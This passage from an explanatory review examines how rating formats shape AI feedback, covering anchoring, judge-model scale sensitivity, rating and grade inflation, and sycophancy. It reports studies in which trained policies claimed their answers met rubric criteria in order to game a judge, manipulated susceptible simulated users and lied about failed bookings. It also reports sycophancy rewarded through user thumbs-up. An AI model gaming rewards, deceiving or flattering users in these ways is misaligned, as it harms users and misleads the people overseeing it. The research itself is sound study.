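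These trials differ somewhat from the MovieLens experiments because a displayed score of 2 gives an up-or-down voter no number to move towards. The score probably influences voters by suggesting that other people liked the comment. This difference hardly matters for the argument about resolution, since an irrelevant, randomly chosen signal still changed people's binary judgments. Binary labels are therefore also susceptible to irrelevant signals, but neither set of experiments tests whether numeric ratings are more so.

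### Changing the range of the scale

Researchers can also look for hidden influences by changing the scale and checking whether the judgments change. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six judge models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six benchmarks, including tests of sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, summaries and open-ended answers. The students worked through the three scales in random order.

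The team measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient, which equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one judge is more lenient than the other, for example by scoring every item a point higher. They also calculated the average gap between the students' and the models' mean scores, as a percentage of the range.

| Scale | Agreement among students | Agreement among models | Agreement between students and models | Average gap |
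|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Agreement is lowest on the middle scale, 0–10, so judgments did not get steadily worse as the scale gained more numbers. The ranking of the scales also depends on the task. Agreement between people and models was highest on 0–10 for open-ended answers, at 0.57, and on 0–100 for sentence similarity, at 0.93. A few individuals may account for much of the dip on the 0–10 scale. Agreement fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10 among the six men but barely changed among the six women.

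The experiment is weaker evidence about resolution than its scales suggest, because Li and colleagues let everyone use fractions on all three. A student could give 3.75 out of 5, so the 0–5 scale did not have to be coarser than the others. The scales differed in range, and perhaps in the habits people brought to them from exam marks or film ratings. The study also had no binary condition.

The judge models' inconsistency across scales is more worrying. The team converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and compared each model's ratings across the three scales. Average agreement was 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for open-ended answers, with one small model, Mistral 7B, at 0.48. RLHF is most useful for open-ended tasks like these, where changing the range of the scale can change a model's judgment of the same answer.

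Choosing the scale on which judge models agree most closely with people would make the models' labels a better substitute for human ratings, but not necessarily harder to exploit. If people and models both overrate confident answers, they can agree perfectly while a policy exploits that bias. Differences in leniency, on the other hand, lower measured agreement even when the policy cannot influence how lenient a rater is.

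### Answers that praise themselves

In the experiments above, the anchors came from a website or from earlier voters, not from the film or comment being rated. None of them tested an answer that gives itself nine out of ten. People's sensitivity to the reliability of a source suggests that such a rating would influence them less. There is direct evidence, however, that training can produce answers that praise themselves and that a judge model will reward this.

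It comes from a study of rubrics. A *rubric* is a list of separate criteria, each of which a judge marks as met or unmet. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, gave each criterion a weight and calculated the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 otherwise. One question asked how the pH of water depends on temperature. Its rubric offered 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that the splitting of water molecules into ions absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. If these were the only criteria, an answer that met the first two would earn 19/23, or 0.83.

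In one version of the training, the policy first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize its score. The team then applied reinforcement learning to scientific and technical questions, with a judge model marking the criteria. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for statements that they were correct, complete or in line with the rubric. One answer, which was supposed to derive a formula from statistical physics, included statements that it contained the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. Another policy's answer to the same question contained actual formulas and scored 0.648.

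Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge model re-mark the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote the text that met each criterion. The average score across all the answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only the flagged answers could lose marks, so their scores must have fallen by about 0.57 on average. A second policy had learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on the policy's own drafts, instead of imitating finished answers. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and its average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. The team suggests that the first policy learned this behavior from the larger model's answers and that reinforcement learning then amplified it.

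Removing the instruction to maximize the score did not solve the problem. In another run, the policy learned to write instructions for an answer, such as "provide a quantitative example", without carrying them out. A rule meant to detect such outlines flagged 42.6% of answers late in training, and re-marking lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The drop in score is better evidence than the number of flagged answers, because the rule could also flag legitimate advice.

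Self-praise of this kind resembles anchoring in that a claim sways the judgment, but it works differently. An anchor pulls an estimate part of the way towards a number. Here the judge graded each criterion yes or no, so it had no number to move towards. It treated the statement that a derivation was present as if it were the derivation. Asking for quotations helped because the judge then had to look for the content. Hiding a displayed rating works by removing the anchor.

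A two-level mark thus offered no protection against a crude trick. It may even have increased the reward for the trick, since a judge that was only half convinced could not give half marks. The total score had more than two levels, but the policy did not need fine gradations to raise it. By step 600, all eight answers to a question received full marks in 41.2% of cases, and these unanimous groups did not push the policy back toward honest answers.

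### Why distorted scores can still beat rankings

Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that raters' scores contain useful information beyond their order, even when an adversary has chosen every rater's scale to be as misleading as possible. Engineers who distrust raters' use of a scale often propose discarding that information and keeping only the order. For example, if a rater gives two answers 6 and 8, they would record only that the second is better.

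The paper's simplest case has two items, A and B, and two raters. A coin flip decides which rater gets which item, and each rater reports one score. Item $i$ has a true value $x_i$, and rater $j$ reports $f_j(x_i)$, where $f_j$ is that rater's personal scale. The scale may be lenient, harsh or very uneven. The paper's title gives an example in which one person's 2 equals the other's 1, but the first person's 3 equals the other's 9. The only requirement is that $f_j$ is strictly increasing, so a rater would always give a better item a higher score.

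Nobody has seen both items, so an engineer with only rankings can do no better than guess. Picking the item with the higher score doesn't always do better. Suppose both values lie between 0 and 1, and rater 1 reports the value itself while rater 2 adds 1. Rater 2's score is always higher, so the rule always picks rater 2's item and is right half the time. Wang and Shah show that every deterministic rule fails to beat guessing for some values and scales.

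Their solution is to pick the higher-scoring item with a probability that grows with the gap between the scores. If the gap is $g$, that probability is

$$\frac{1 + w(g)}{2}, \qquad \text{for example with } w(g) = \frac{g}{1+g}$$

A gap of zero gives even odds, and a very large gap makes the choice almost certain. Other functions also work, as long as $w$ keeps increasing and stays between 0 and 1.

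Suppose A has a value of 0.8 and B a value of 0.3, with the same two raters.

| Assignment | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 gets A, rater 2 gets B | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| Rater 1 gets B, rater 2 gets A | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 80.0% |

The two assignments are equally likely, so the rule picks the better item 56.7% of the time. Rater 2's generosity puts B ahead in the first row and A ahead in the second, but A's lead is larger because A is also the better item. This holds for any pair of increasing scales. Each rater would give A more than B, so

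$$f_1(x_A) + f_2(x_A) > f_1(x_B) + f_2(x_B)$$

and moving two terms across gives

$$f_2(x_A) - f_1(x_B) > f_2(x_B) - f_1(x_A)$$

The left side is A's lead under the second assignment, and the right side is B's lead under the first. The larger leads favor A whatever the adversary does. The rule gives more weight to larger leads, so it is right more than half the time.

The advantage can be very small. In a simulation with one rater who always added 1, the rule made about 9% fewer errors than guessing. With two perfectly calibrated raters, it made about 25% fewer, although picking the higher score would have made none. The principle extends to larger problems. When many raters each score one of two items, comparing the two averages or medians can do no better than guessing if the scales are bad enough, no matter how many raters there are, but applying the randomized rule to pairs of raters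 and taking a majority vote always does better. Wang and Shah also show that scores beat rankings when each rater scores two items out of a longer list, provided that the true order is random.

Wang and Shah limit their claim to careful judgments such as peer review. In quick online tasks, people's scores may contradict their own rankings, and ranking is often easier and faster. Rating each answer in a few seconds may be closer to these quick tasks than to peer review. The theorem still refutes the general claim that scores from miscalibrated raters contain nothing useful beyond their order. But correcting such scores is hard. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a program chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who found that adjusting for differences between reviewers generally did significant harm.

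### When the answer changes the scale

The adversary in the theorem can give each rater any increasing scale, even one designed with the two items in mind, but the scale has to stay the same whichever item the rater receives. An anchor or a compliment inside an answer breaks this assumption, because the score then depends on how much the answer sways the rater as well as on its value. The same person can then give a worse answer a higher score.

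Suppose item B contains a remark that adds 0.7 to either rater's score. Rater 1 would give it 1.0 and rater 2 would give it 2.0, while A's scores stay at 0.8 and 1.8. If rater 1 gets A, B leads by 1.2 and the rule picks A 22.7% of the time. If rater 2 gets A, A leads by 0.8 and the rule picks it 72.2% of the time. On average, the rule picks A 47.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

B is worse than A by 0.5, and with these two scales the rule still beats guessing as long as the compliment adds less than 0.5 on average. If it swayed only rater 2, the average effect would be 0.35, and the rule would still pick A 51.4% of the time. Training, however, reinforces whatever remarks raise the policy's reward, so the policy may well find ones that add 0.5 or more.

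Switching to comparisons would not restore the guarantee. When the remark sways both raters, each would prefer B if they saw the two answers together, since one scores B 1.0 against 0.8 and the other scores it 2.0 against 1.8. Comparisons would therefore select the worse answer every time, while the randomized rule for scores selects it 52.5% of the time. Comparisons would do better only if the remark swayed raters less when they could read a plain answer beside it.

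## Inflation of online ratings and university grades

Online sellers depend on their star ratings and students on their grades, so both have good reason to push the numbers up. Marketplaces and universities have recorded these numbers for years, so we can see how a scale holds up under steady pressure from the people being rated. *Rating inflation* is a rise in ratings without a matching rise in quality or satisfaction. It affects most scales with few levels too, so these records don't provide a strong argument for coarse feedback in AI training.

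### Separating inflation from improvement

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) found rising average scores in five online marketplaces: two labor markets, a home-sharing site, a site for renting out durable goods and a marketplace for services. The most detailed data came from one of the labor markets, where employers hire people for remote jobs such as programming and data entry. After each job, the employer rates the worker from 1 to 5 on six criteria, and the site combines these into one score. The average score rose from 3.74 at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. The share of perfect scores rose from 33% to 85%.

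Better workers or better matching could also have raised the scores. To separate these improvements from inflation, the team used the comments that employers wrote alongside their ratings. They trained a model to predict scores from comments, using only data from a short early period, and then applied it to later comments. Each prediction estimates the score an employer with the same opinion would have given under the early standards.

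Actual scores rose from 3.96 to 4.86 between early 2006 and early 2016, but the predicted score reached only 4.25. The share of the increase due to inflation is therefore

$$\frac{4.86 - 4.25}{4.86 - 3.96} \approx 68\%$$

and the remaining third or so reflects greater satisfaction. Filippas and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because written praise may inflate too. They also compared identical phrases across the years. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

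The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), attributed at least 35–45% of the rise to inflation. The abstract of the journal version, *Reputation Inflation* (2022), attributes "much" of it to inflation without giving a figure. The method can also overstate inflation, because comments are a noisy guide to satisfaction and predictions from noisy data tend to understate real changes. If the predicted score captured only 60% of the true improvement, the true improvement would be 0.48 stars instead of 0.29, and inflation would account for 46% of the rise. The paper applied the method to only one marketplace, so inflation's share of the rise in the other four could be higher or lower.

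### When private ratings became public

Stronger evidence comes from a second, private rating that the site added. The site told employers that neither workers nor other employers would see it. At first, the private rating asked whether they would hire the worker again, and about 15% answered "definitely not" or "probably not". During the same period, fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Among employers who said they would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% still gave at least four stars publicly. Hardly any employers gave a worker a bad public rating and a good private one.

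In June 2014 the site replaced the question with a 0–10 scale. Over the next nine months the private scores fell while the public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. In March 2015 the site began displaying each worker's average private score. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so workers could not tell who gave which score.

Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. On average, the gap between the private score and the score predicted from the comments widened by 0.13 points, about 8% of its standard deviation. In the team's preferred analysis, which compares each employer's ratings before and after the change, there was an immediate increase of 0.07 points and a further 0.01 points each month. These effects are modest, but employers used the same 0–10 scale before and after March 2015, so the number of levels can't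 explain why they became more generous.

Workers could not identify and punish a strict rater, so Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to employers' reluctance to harm a worker's prospects. They also mention that workers may have started asking for good private scores once these mattered, as they already commonly did for public ratings. In a survey described in the paper's 2017 version, 20% of employers said they had felt pressure to leave better public feedback.

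### Two-level scales also inflate

The team's mathematical model of inflation uses only two ratings, good and bad. A job either succeeds or fails, and an employer who reports a failure honestly gets a benefit $b$, such as the satisfaction of telling the truth. The bad rating lowers the worker's future pay by $\Delta w$, and the employer feels a fraction $c$ of that loss, through guilt or the worker's complaints. The employer gives a failed job a good rating if

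$$b \leq c\,\Delta w$$

Suppose half the workers succeed 80% of the time and the other half 20%, so that half of all jobs succeed. Let honesty be worth a tenth as much as a successful job, and let $c$ vary evenly between 0 and 1 across employers. In equilibrium, only 43% of employers report failures honestly, and 78% of all ratings are good, so ratings can be substantially inflated even with only two levels.

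A finer scale does give inflation more room in one respect. In the two-level model, a bad rating reduces the worker's pay by less as dishonesty spreads, because a good rating no longer means much, and this slows the inflation. With the numbers above, the pay penalty falls from 0.36 of the value of a successful job when everyone is honest to 0.18 when almost nobody is. With five stars, however, raters can first stop giving two stars, then three, until even four stars look like a complaint and harm the worker. Each step makes the next one more likely. In ride-hailing, for example, Filippas and colleagues cite data from Chicago in early 2017, when nearly 90% of UberX trips had five stars, and note that people widely regard anything less as bad, so the five-star scale has about two levels in practice.

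eBay has had coarse ratings from early on. Buyers can mark a transaction positive, neutral or negative, yet the median seller in the data that Filippas and colleagues cite had 100% positive ratings, and a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.2%. Until 2008, a seller could answer a complaint by giving the buyer a negative rating in return. eBay then removed that option but kept the three levels. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) followed sellers through the change using a separate set of eBay ratings, which the site displayed only as averages, so a seller couldn't identify an individual buyer's score. Sellers with poor ratings before the change tended to get better ones afterward, though they still trailed the others. Buyers had become freer to complain and were also more satisfied, which suggests that honest feedback improved the service. Adding or removing levels had nothing to do with it.

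Inflated ratings can still contain plenty of information. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) combines eBay data with a survey to model how quickly buyers learn about a seller. In the model, buyers correctly identify the seller's type more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions, even though the ratings are biased. As with averaged thumbs votes, even the difference between 98% and 100% positive is informative with enough transactions.

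### Changing the levels or their meaning

Some websites have replaced stars with thumbs. YouTube reported on its blog in 2009 that users gave nearly all videos five stars, and switched to a thumbs up or down the next year. Netflix made the same change in 2017, after tests in which users gave more than twice as many ratings with thumbs as with stars. In 2022 it made its scale finer again by adding a double thumbs up for films and shows that people loved.

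None of these changes shows that thumbs are harder to inflate. YouTube's users already treated five stars as a thumbs up, and Netflix measured how many people rated, not how honestly. More ratings reduce random error, but Sterner (2026) warns in *Biases in online reputation systems* that efforts to collect more can worsen errors that shift the average, such as fake reviews. Amazon, for example, stopped requiring a written review and introduced one-click ratings. *Harvesting Ratings* uses this change as an example and studies firms that build up good ratings strategically. In its model, this behavior inflates reputations until buyers hesitate to trust even a newcomer with a good rating.

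Booking.com switched from smiley faces to a 10-point scale. According to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), the distribution of its ratings changed. This shows that the format affects ratings, but not which format tracks quality better. The same paper describes a more informative experiment by Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari, who randomly varied the wording of a rating question on an online labor market. Inflation fell significantly when the levels had demanding descriptions such as "the best I have ever hired".

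The wording probably helps because five stars have no fixed meaning, so an employer can give them to an average worker without saying anything false. It is harder to justify calling several average workers the best ever, and an employer can't honestly say it of everyone. But a newly worded question has no history of inflation, and a short trial can't show how long the improvement would last. Employers also gave candid private scores at first on Filippas and colleagues' site, but those scores began to inflate once they affected workers' prospects.

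### Grades and the people who give them

At universities, professors grade students and students evaluate professors, and the two ratings affect each other. Student evaluations often count toward a professor's promotion. A professor who grades generously may get better evaluations.

Scott Carrell and James West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Professors whose students did well in an introductory course received better evaluations, but those students tended to do worse in later, more advanced courses. Sections of the same course shared an exam, so generous marking alone can't explain the result. Some professors may have earned better evaluations by teaching to the exam at the expense of deeper understanding.

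A policy at Wellesley College gives more direct evidence about leniency. From 2004, the college limited the average grade in most introductory and intermediate courses to a B+. The limit affected many humanities and social science departments, but economics and the sciences already graded below it. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Kristin Butcher, Patrick McEwan and Akila Weerapana, 2014) compared the two groups before and after the change. Professors in the affected departments complied, mostly by giving fewer of the highest grades, and their student evaluations fell relative to those in other departments, though students may have been punishing the policy as well as the professor.

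The policy also reduced enrollment and the number of majors in the affected departments, and widened gaps in grades between racial groups. A professor or department that grades more strictly than others will lose students to them, which is one reason grade inflation is hard to reverse.

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) voted to cap A grades across the college. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* reports that flat A's, not counting A-minuses, rose from 24% of letter grades in 2005 to 60% in 2025. Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* puts the recent share at two-thirds and adds that the median grade average at graduation rose from 3.56 to 3.83 in 15 years, on a scale where 4.0 is a straight A. These figures don't show how much of the increase is due to inflation and how much to better work.

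The faculty voted on three proposals:

- **A cap on A's.** From fall 2027, professors may give A's to 20% of the students in a course plus four more. The vote was 458 to 201.
- **Percentile ranks.** The college will use students' average percentile rank instead of their grade average to decide internal honors and prizes. It won't print the rank on transcripts. The vote was 498 to 157.
- **A third level for ungraded courses.** Courses can opt out of the cap by marking students only "satisfactory" or "unsatisfactory". A proposal to add "satisfactory-plus" failed by 364 votes to 292.

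The extra four A's make the cap much looser in small courses. A seminar of 10 students can have six A's, or 60%, while a lecture with 150 students can have 34, or 23%. Supporters expect A's to fall to about a third of all letter grades. The cap doesn't cover A-minuses, so grades could bunch up there instead.

Harvard thus kept a two-level option but didn't rely on it to curb inflation. The main reforms ration the top grade and introduce a percentile ranking, which is finer than letter grades. A "satisfactory" grade also can't prevent too many high marks, because a course can mark every student satisfactory. Courses graded this way won't count toward the percentile rank. The faculty will review the policy after three years, so evidence on its effects won't be available soon.

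### When coarse grades tell people more

Economists have found that a coarser grade works better than an exact score under some conditions. Their arguments depend on how people respond to the grade.

In *Coarse Grades* (2018), Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen consider sellers who decide whether to apply for a quality certificate. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect, and a certificate costs 40. If the certificate shows the exact score, only sellers above 80 apply. A seller at 80 would earn 80 − 40 = 40 with a certificate and the same without one, because uncertified sellers range from 0 to 80 and buyers pay them the average, 40. Buyers therefore learn only that uncertified sellers are no better than 80.

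Now suppose the certificate shows only that the seller scored at least 50. Certified sellers average 75 and the rest average 25. Certification raises a seller's price by 50, which is more than the certificate costs, so every eligible seller applies. Buyers know less about each certified seller but can tell which sellers are in the better half.

| What the certificate shows | Sellers who apply | Buyers' average squared error |
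|---|---|---|
| No certificate available | None | 833 |
| Exact score | Above 80 | 427 |
| Pass at 50 | Above 50 | 208 |
| Pass from 40 to 80, exact score above 80 | Above 40 | 107 |

The last row does best because it hides detail only where doing so leads more sellers to apply. A seller just above 40 benefits from being grouped with better ones, while those above 80 would apply anyway. This result depends on the cost of the certificate. If it cost 10, sellers above 20 would apply for an exact score, and buyers' error would be 7, compared with 208 for the pass–fail certificate.

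In *Grading Exams* (2010), Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos examine how grading affects students' effort. Suppose two students care only about which of them gets the higher grade. The stronger student scores 80–99 if they work and 70–79 if they don't, while the weaker student scores 50–59 if they work and 40–49 if they don't. If the teacher announces exact scores, the stronger student always gets the higher grade, so neither gains anything by working.

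Suppose instead that 90 or more is an A, 50–89 a B and anything lower a C. The weaker student gets a B by working, and ties with the stronger student whenever the stronger one misses an A. If the stronger student's scores are evenly spread, that happens half the time. The stronger student needs to work for a chance at the A, because a B only ties. Both now have a reason to study. Two levels would not be enough, because a pass mark of 50 would motivate only the weaker student and a pass mark of 90 only the stronger.

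Neither argument gives much support to coarse labels in AI training, because a policy doesn't choose whether to be graded or weigh the effort of a good answer against the prestige of a high rank. The participation argument applies more closely to raters. Users choose whether to give feedback, and more of them may click thumbs-up or thumbs-down than fill in a 10-point scale. The additional judgments could improve the data, but each judgment wouldn't be harder to influence.

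### Which pressures act on people who rate AI answers

Many of the pressures that inflate ratings depend on a relationship between the rater and the person being rated. That relationship is weaker or missing when people rate AI answers. Paid raters also differ from ordinary users in important ways.

| Pressure | Marketplaces and universities | Paid raters of AI answers | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
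| Reluctance to harm the rated party | Strong | Weak | Possible, through politeness |
| Fear of retaliation | Common | Absent | Largely absent |
| Public display of ratings | Common for online ratings | Rare | Rare |
| Silence of dissatisfied raters | Common for online ratings | Rare | Likely |
| Attempts by the rated party to please the rater | Common | Present in the answers | Present in the answers |

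A language model has no livelihood to lose, so raters have little reason to protect it from a bad label, but they may still be polite to it. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney had people work with a computer and then evaluate its performance. People gave better evaluations when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper. A chatbot that ends its answer by asking whether it helped might get better ratings for the same reason, though today's users may behave differently.

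Retaliation hardly applies to AI training, because the policy has no power over the rater's income or reputation. Paid raters may feel pressure from the company that checks their work, but this is more likely to make them follow the instructions or agree with other raters than to raise every score. Ratings are also rarely displayed publicly, since most feedback goes into a private training dataset, where raters can't see the average rise and adjust to it.

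However, ratings can inflate even without concern for the person being rated. On a wine-review site, where a low score hurts no individual the reviewer has dealt with, the average rating rose from 3.67 in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while scores predicted from the written reviews stayed almost flat. Filippas and colleagues expected inflation to be weaker in impersonal settings like this, and it was much smaller than on the labor market they studied. Raters may have copied the habits of other users.

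Missing feedback is a problem mainly for chatbots that rely on users for feedback. The 2017 study found that employers who gave bad private ratings were much more likely to leave no public rating. If disappointed chatbot users close the window while happy ones press thumbs up, the approval rate will be too high. A policy could raise it further without satisfying more users by making dissatisfied ones less likely to respond.

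The closest parallel is between a chatbot and a lenient professor, since both judge the work of people who then rate them. A chatbot that praises a weak essay may get a thumbs up from the essay's writer for much the same reason that a generous grader gets a good evaluation. Professional standards and other motives limit how lenient the professor becomes, but training a chatbot only on such ratings has no such limit.

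A general rise in ratings would also do less damage in AI training than in a marketplace. If raters add one point to every answer, the ordering stays the same, and algorithms such as GRPO subtract the average reward anyway. Scores bunched at the top are more harmful because they no longer separate good answers from excellent ones. A change in standards between rounds of data collection can also be harmful. For example, raters might give answers of equal quality an average of 3.7 in one round and 4.2 in the next. If the later answers happen to be longer, a reward model fitted to both rounds may attribute the extra half point to length. The policy then earns reward by writing still longer answers, although raters never preferred length.

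### Fewer levels, quotas and rankings

Reducing the number of levels is different from limiting how many high marks a rater can give, though the two are often confused. A thumbs up or down has only two levels, but a rater can still approve of everything. Harvard's cap keeps every letter grade but limits the number of A's. A ranking goes further by assigning each position only once.

If four essays deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, a teacher who becomes one point more generous gives them 3, 4, 5 and 5, so the best two now look the same. With a pass mark of 4, three essays pass instead of two. Another point of generosity makes the scores 4, 5, 5 and 5. The scores still show which essay is weakest, but all four now pass. A quota of two A's would still go to the best two essays, and a ranking would still put all four in order, as long as the teacher can still tell which essays are better.

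Choosing between two answers cancels a rater's leniency because only one answer in each pair can win, which works like a quota. Graded comparisons, in which the rater also marks how much better one answer is, have the same limit. Thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings don't, so a lenient rater can approve every answer. The protection against leniency therefore comes from comparing answers, not from having only two levels.

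This protection also makes real improvement harder to see. If every essay in a class improves, the quota still allows only two A's. Similarly, comparing two answers from the same version of a policy always gives an average win rate of 50%, so the win rate can show progress only when the policy competes against its own earlier answers. Training can still work with same-version comparisons because it needs only the differences between answers, but engineers need some other measure to tell whether the whole system is improving.

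Quotas also make each high mark more valuable. Richard Thomas, a Harvard classicist who opposed the cap, warned in Harvard Magazine that it would probably lead to "cut-throat competition" in small classes. Students might compete by doing better work or by seeking the professor's favor. If an essay that deserves a 3 gains two points by flattering the teacher, it gets an A alongside the essays that earned one when A's are unlimited, but under a quota of two it takes an A from the essay that deserved a 4. Similarly, when a rater compares two answers, a compliment in only one of them can make it win over a better answer.

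## Flattery under thumbs, comparisons and numeric ratings

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. People reward it whether they press thumbs up, choose between two answers or give a score. It is harder to say how much the format affects this, because each of the main experiments used only one format, and they also differed in their participants, questions and kind of flattery.

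### Thumbs and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that the company withdrew within days. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the problem was clear, and engineers changed the model's standing instructions that night. They began restoring the previous version on Monday.

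OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small shift in weights can reverse what training rewards. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 3 points above. Flattery loses 0.6 points overall if thumbs have a weight of 10%, but gains 0.2 if their weight is 30%.

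The episode is only moderate evidence against thumbs ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not report a training run that left out only the thumbs signal. It called its explanation an early assessment. Comparisons didn't reveal the problem either. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their usage. The results looked good overall, though OpenAI gives no separate figures for each measure. The only warning came from expert testers who felt the model's behavior was slightly off, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

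OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That criticism is about when people give feedback, not how many levels the rating scale has. A score out of five given at the same moment as a thumbs-up would be just as short-term.

Ratings from Anthropic's users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, and a thumbs-up given earlier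 could not reflect that regret. The team also found that a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more harmful answer.

### Training on simulated approval

Neither company's account isolates the effect of training a policy on user approval alone. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, in four settings.

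| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks and encourage it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

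Another language model played the user and rated the policy's replies from 1 to 10. The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. It treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. The team trained the policy on these examples, had it hold new conversations, and trained it again. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

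In the therapy setting, the team also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% would, the policy learned to recognize them from background notes that described them as gullible or dependent, and it behaved properly with nearly everyone else. In one variant, the two kinds of user differed only in their favorite color, and the policy still learned to target the susceptible ones, who liked red. In another, both kinds opened with identical messages, so the policy had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

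These results show that two-level labels can teach a policy to manipulate people. The team didn't test whether training directly on the 1–10 ratings would have been worse. The conversion to thumbs kept the conversations with the most extreme ratings, which would include successful manipulation. Thumbs from real users might not reflect some of the differences that this procedure captured.

The team compared coarse and fine judgments in one of its attempted remedies, which used a separate judge model to screen out harmful conversations before training. The judge gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a five-point harm score with a cutoff, and neither was clearly better across the settings. In the booking task, screening stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy learned to steer users away from booking instead. Another attempted remedy, adding ordinary safety data,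 did little in the therapy setting, even when that data made up 75% of the training examples.

These findings are limited evidence about real users because they come from a simulation. The team wrote the instructions that made some simulated users susceptible, and the booking tool always failed. The experiment therefore shows that training can find and exploit a weakness in a small group, but it doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

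### Comparisons between agreeable and truthful answers

In a comparison, a rater can see a correction next to a flattering answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether this is enough for the rater to prefer the correction. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for comment. A language model then produced persuasive answers that agreed with the user.

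The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these sycophantic answers higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates how strongly it favored agreement, because the plain corrections were single sentences such as "I don't think that's right," and a full paragraph may have scored higher partly because it said more. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

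The team then showed the sycophantic answers and the full corrections to paid crowdworkers, five for each pair. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconception, so they had no personal reason to enjoy the agreement, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. Their mistakes therefore show that raters can prefer a falsehood because it is persuasive, which is a different weakness from liking flattery.

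Everyday preference data gives a better idea of how often people choose the answer that agrees with them. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset using 23 features, such as truthfulness and friendliness, and used those features to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

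Unlike the earlier analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sycophancy from agreement with a user who is right. A judge model assessed whether each user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer in three datasets. The margin is the share of pairs in which that answer won minus the share in which it lost.

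| Dataset | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | More agreeable answer lost | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
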